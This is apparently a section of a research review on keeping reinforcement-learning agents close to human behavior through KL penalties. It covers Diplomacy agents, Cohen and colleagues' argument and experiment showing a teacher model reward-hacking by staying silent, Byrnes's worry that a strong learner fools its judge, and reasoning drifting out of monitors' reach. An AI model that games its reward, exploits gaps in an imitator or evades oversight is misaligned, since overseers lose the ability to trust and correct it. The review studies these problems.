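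*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built the penalty into training as well. Its agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for departing from a fixed model that imitated human players. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI player and six humans. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points, where an even split would be 14 percent. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins of error were too wide to show that either was better than the best humans.

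An agent called DORA, which learned without human data, came 32nd with a score of 13 percent, although it had been superhuman at a two-player version of the game. Starting from human play was not enough to fix this. Another agent began by imitating people and then trained without a penalty, and its moves became less and less like theirs as training went on.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a later agent that played the full game with messages. A language model trained on human players' messages wrote Cicero's messages, while a separate planner chose its moves and set the goals for those messages. In 40 online games, Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

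### Why games suit the method

In Diplomacy, penalizing an agent for departing from human behavior raises its score. Players can cooperate in many ways, but people use only a few of them, and an agent that invents its own conventions can't find allies. In a two-player game like Go, where nobody needs an ally, AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games and did better than earlier versions that used them.

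Games also have exact scores, so an agent that scores well has done what its designers wanted. Cicero could learn from records of more than 125,000 human games, and the worst that could happen was a lost game.

The penalties were also too weak to offer much safety on their own. Cicero picked the move with the highest value of:

expected score + 0.003 × log(human probability)

To gain 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 1, Cicero would choose a move that people make 22,000 times less often than the alternative. After the first turn, Diplodocus gave the penalty a weight 30 times smaller than Cicero's. Diplodocus probably stayed human-like mainly because the penalty had shaped its training and because it considered at most 30 likely moves each turn. A system that acts in the world with a flawed reward would need a much stricter penalty.

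### What an imitator can't rule out

Even a strict penalty may fail, because it measures the agent's distance from a model of people, not from the people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, shows that an agent can be close to an imitator that is itself close to the humans it learned from, and still be infinitely far from those humans. For example, the clerk never sends money to the wrong account, but a learner that averages three hypotheses about the clerk gives that mistake a probability of about 1 in 300. An agent that is certain to send the next payment to the wrong account has a KL divergence of only 5.7 from this learner, but an infinite divergence from the clerk.

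More data would help with ordinary invoices, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps very little in new situations. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes identical predictions until some new event occurs and then predicts reward-seeking, so data from before the event can't distinguish them. A predictor that favors simple explanations gives the first more probability only to the extent that the second takes longer to write down. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first's probability. An agent could wait for the event and pursue reward from then on, with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats.

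A real plan would take more than 20 bits to specify, but the number of bits doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how well the demonstrators behaved. The permitted divergence therefore has to be small. It can grow only extremely slowly with more data, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, a problem that developers of self-driving cars also face with road conditions.

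The proof concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real model. They had Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second copy of Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded. This copy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

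The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty line often led to an empty reply, which the scorer rated as neutral, and short exchanges left room for more of them. With a budget of 20, the teacher used much of it early to establish the pattern, and staying silent after that used almost none. With a budget of 10, it established the pattern only some of the time. A budget of 10 is enough to guarantee something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

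Another language model preferred the untrained teacher's conversations 85 percent of the time over those of the teacher with a budget of 10, and 89 percent of the time over those of the teacher with a budget of 20. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, the teacher with a budget of 20 was silent even more often, although its average divergence per word fell. Developers who track only the divergence per word could miss such a change.

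The experiment shows that an agent can exploit unlikely, simple behavior that an imitator has failed to rule out. It involved only a few training runs, though, and a silent teacher is not dangerous. The theoretical argument also requires that the best way to earn reward is usually simple, which the experiment didn't test.

### A more cautious imitator

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring an agent's divergence from an imitator that asks for help. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, this imitator never gives an action of its own a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator, so a budget that limits the first divergence also limits the second. In the clerk's case, the imitator gives diverting the money a probability of zero, so no finite budget would allow it.

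The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask a person what to do. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing several models as a first step, but hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. The guarantee is strongest for things people never do. With a budget of 10, an agent could still always do something that the demonstrator does once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to produce "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best that reinforcement learning could achieve.

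*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal by Gwern Branwen, applies a looser version of the idea to assistants that imitate a single user. The assistant would ask its user when unsure and learn from each correction. Branwen, who has founded a startup to build such assistants, thinks they could act alone more than 99 percent of the time, but doesn't expect them to solve the broader problem of aligning AI.

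### Does reward training erase what imitation taught?

Byrnes argued that learning from its score would erase the kindness the Pac-Man player had learned from people. The Diplomacy agent that began by imitating people and then drifted away from human play is a real example of this, and Diplodocus shows that a fixed penalty can prevent this drift.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with systems that keep learning for years. Their developers would probably have to update the imitator too. Suppose they train the Pac-Man player with a weight of 1, but measure each new round's penalty from the previous round's player instead of the original humans. Each round multiplies the odds of eating a ghost by 2.7. After ten rounds the player eats 96 percent of the ghosts, the same as if the developers had used a weight of 0.1 from the start. A penalty that is strict in every round can therefore allow almost any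 change in the long run.

One respondent thought reward training need not have this effect. People also learn from results, but they interpret their experiences through their existing values and often notice when a goal they have set starts to conflict with those values. Developers could likewise keep training a system's character while it learns, or have it check its own behavior against that character.

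Byrnes replied that character training works because of how people write. A model that starts with a promise to be honest tends to continue honestly because human authors usually do. If everyone who made that promise in writing then lied, the same training would produce a dishonest model. The further a model moves from human text, the less reason we have to expect this training to work. Using a separate, unchanging model as a judge would avoid this problem, but Byrnes expects a strong learner to find ways to fool the judge. Byrnes also expects a weak correction to fail to keep up with the learner's drift.

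Neither of them had a working system to test. The answer probably depends on how often the reward conflicts with the character. In Pac-Man, the two conflict every time the player can eat a ghost. A reward for correct proofs would rarely give a system a reason to be unkind.

### How far do language models move?

Reinforcement learning seems to change language models less than it could in theory. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from it. It trains the model on the model's own outputs, so it mostly strengthens things the model already does, but further training by imitation can pull a model toward any text its developers choose.

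Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the further models move, the more of their old skills they forget. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in different experiments, which corresponds to about 27 percent of the variation. KL divergence is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a model's other behavior has changed.

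Reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions mostly at a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of a base model and its reinforcement-trained versions on the same mathematical solutions. The predictions were nearly the same as the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions for a version trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98 percent for a version with stricter limits. Swapping the trained model's choices into a small share of the base model's output recovered the improvement from training, and the reverse swap removed it. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the changes are sparse, and that training concentrates on tokens to which the model had assigned low probability.

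In some models, the first two tokens of an answer matter most. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". This raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 42 to 78 percent without further training. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. In a separate training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14 to 65 percent.

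If a model always uses an opening that the base model uses 14 percent of the time, its KL divergence from the base model is only about 2. So a model can improve greatly while staying close to what it imitated, as the developers of KL penalties hope. But the silent teacher used the same shortcut, making a small early change that redirected everything after it.

The base model was also not a pure imitation of people, because its training data included AI-written text. "Okay" works as an opening because it begins 83 percent of the AI-written reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, opening with "Chicken" raised the retrained model's score from 2.4 to 37.2 percent. Keeping a model close to such a base therefore keeps it partly close to other AI systems.

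### Can people still read the reasoning?

Training a model with rewards for correct answers doesn't require its reasoning to make sense to anyone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this training places no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of examples does. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach.

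Sullivan and Koller's second proof is less worrying than it sounds. By their measure, a model that never makes a mistake people sometimes make is infinitely far from human language, even if it explains every answer in plain English. They argue that if people usually reason wrongly about a problem, a model that keeps that reasoning but answers correctly must be using words differently than people do. But the model could instead learn to choose the correct reasoning that people write only occasionally.

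Sullivan and Koller's experiments are better evidence of a practical problem, which is that a model's reasoning can become harder for other models to follow. They trained each of three small models on school mathematics in two ways, by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Other models then guessed each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Reinforcement learning made the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning harder to follow than imitation did. It had almost no such effect on Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and improved mostly by learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when it has to find a new way to solve a task. Llama and Gemma models from separate training runs also had more trouble following one another, so a version of the same model from another run may not be a reliable monitor.

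Larger models sometimes drift further from human behavior. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often mixed nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read. However, *r1 cot illegibility revisited* had difficulty reproducing the R1 result after rerunning the code with a different company hosting the model, and another researcher reported similar difficulty. Some of the nonsense may have come from how the model was run.

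A contributor to a discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* quoted OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and attributed this to drift, since nothing had rewarded the model for writing like a person. Developers can add such a reward, but it may make the model somewhat less accurate. When DeepSeek penalized an early version of R1 for mixing languages, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell.
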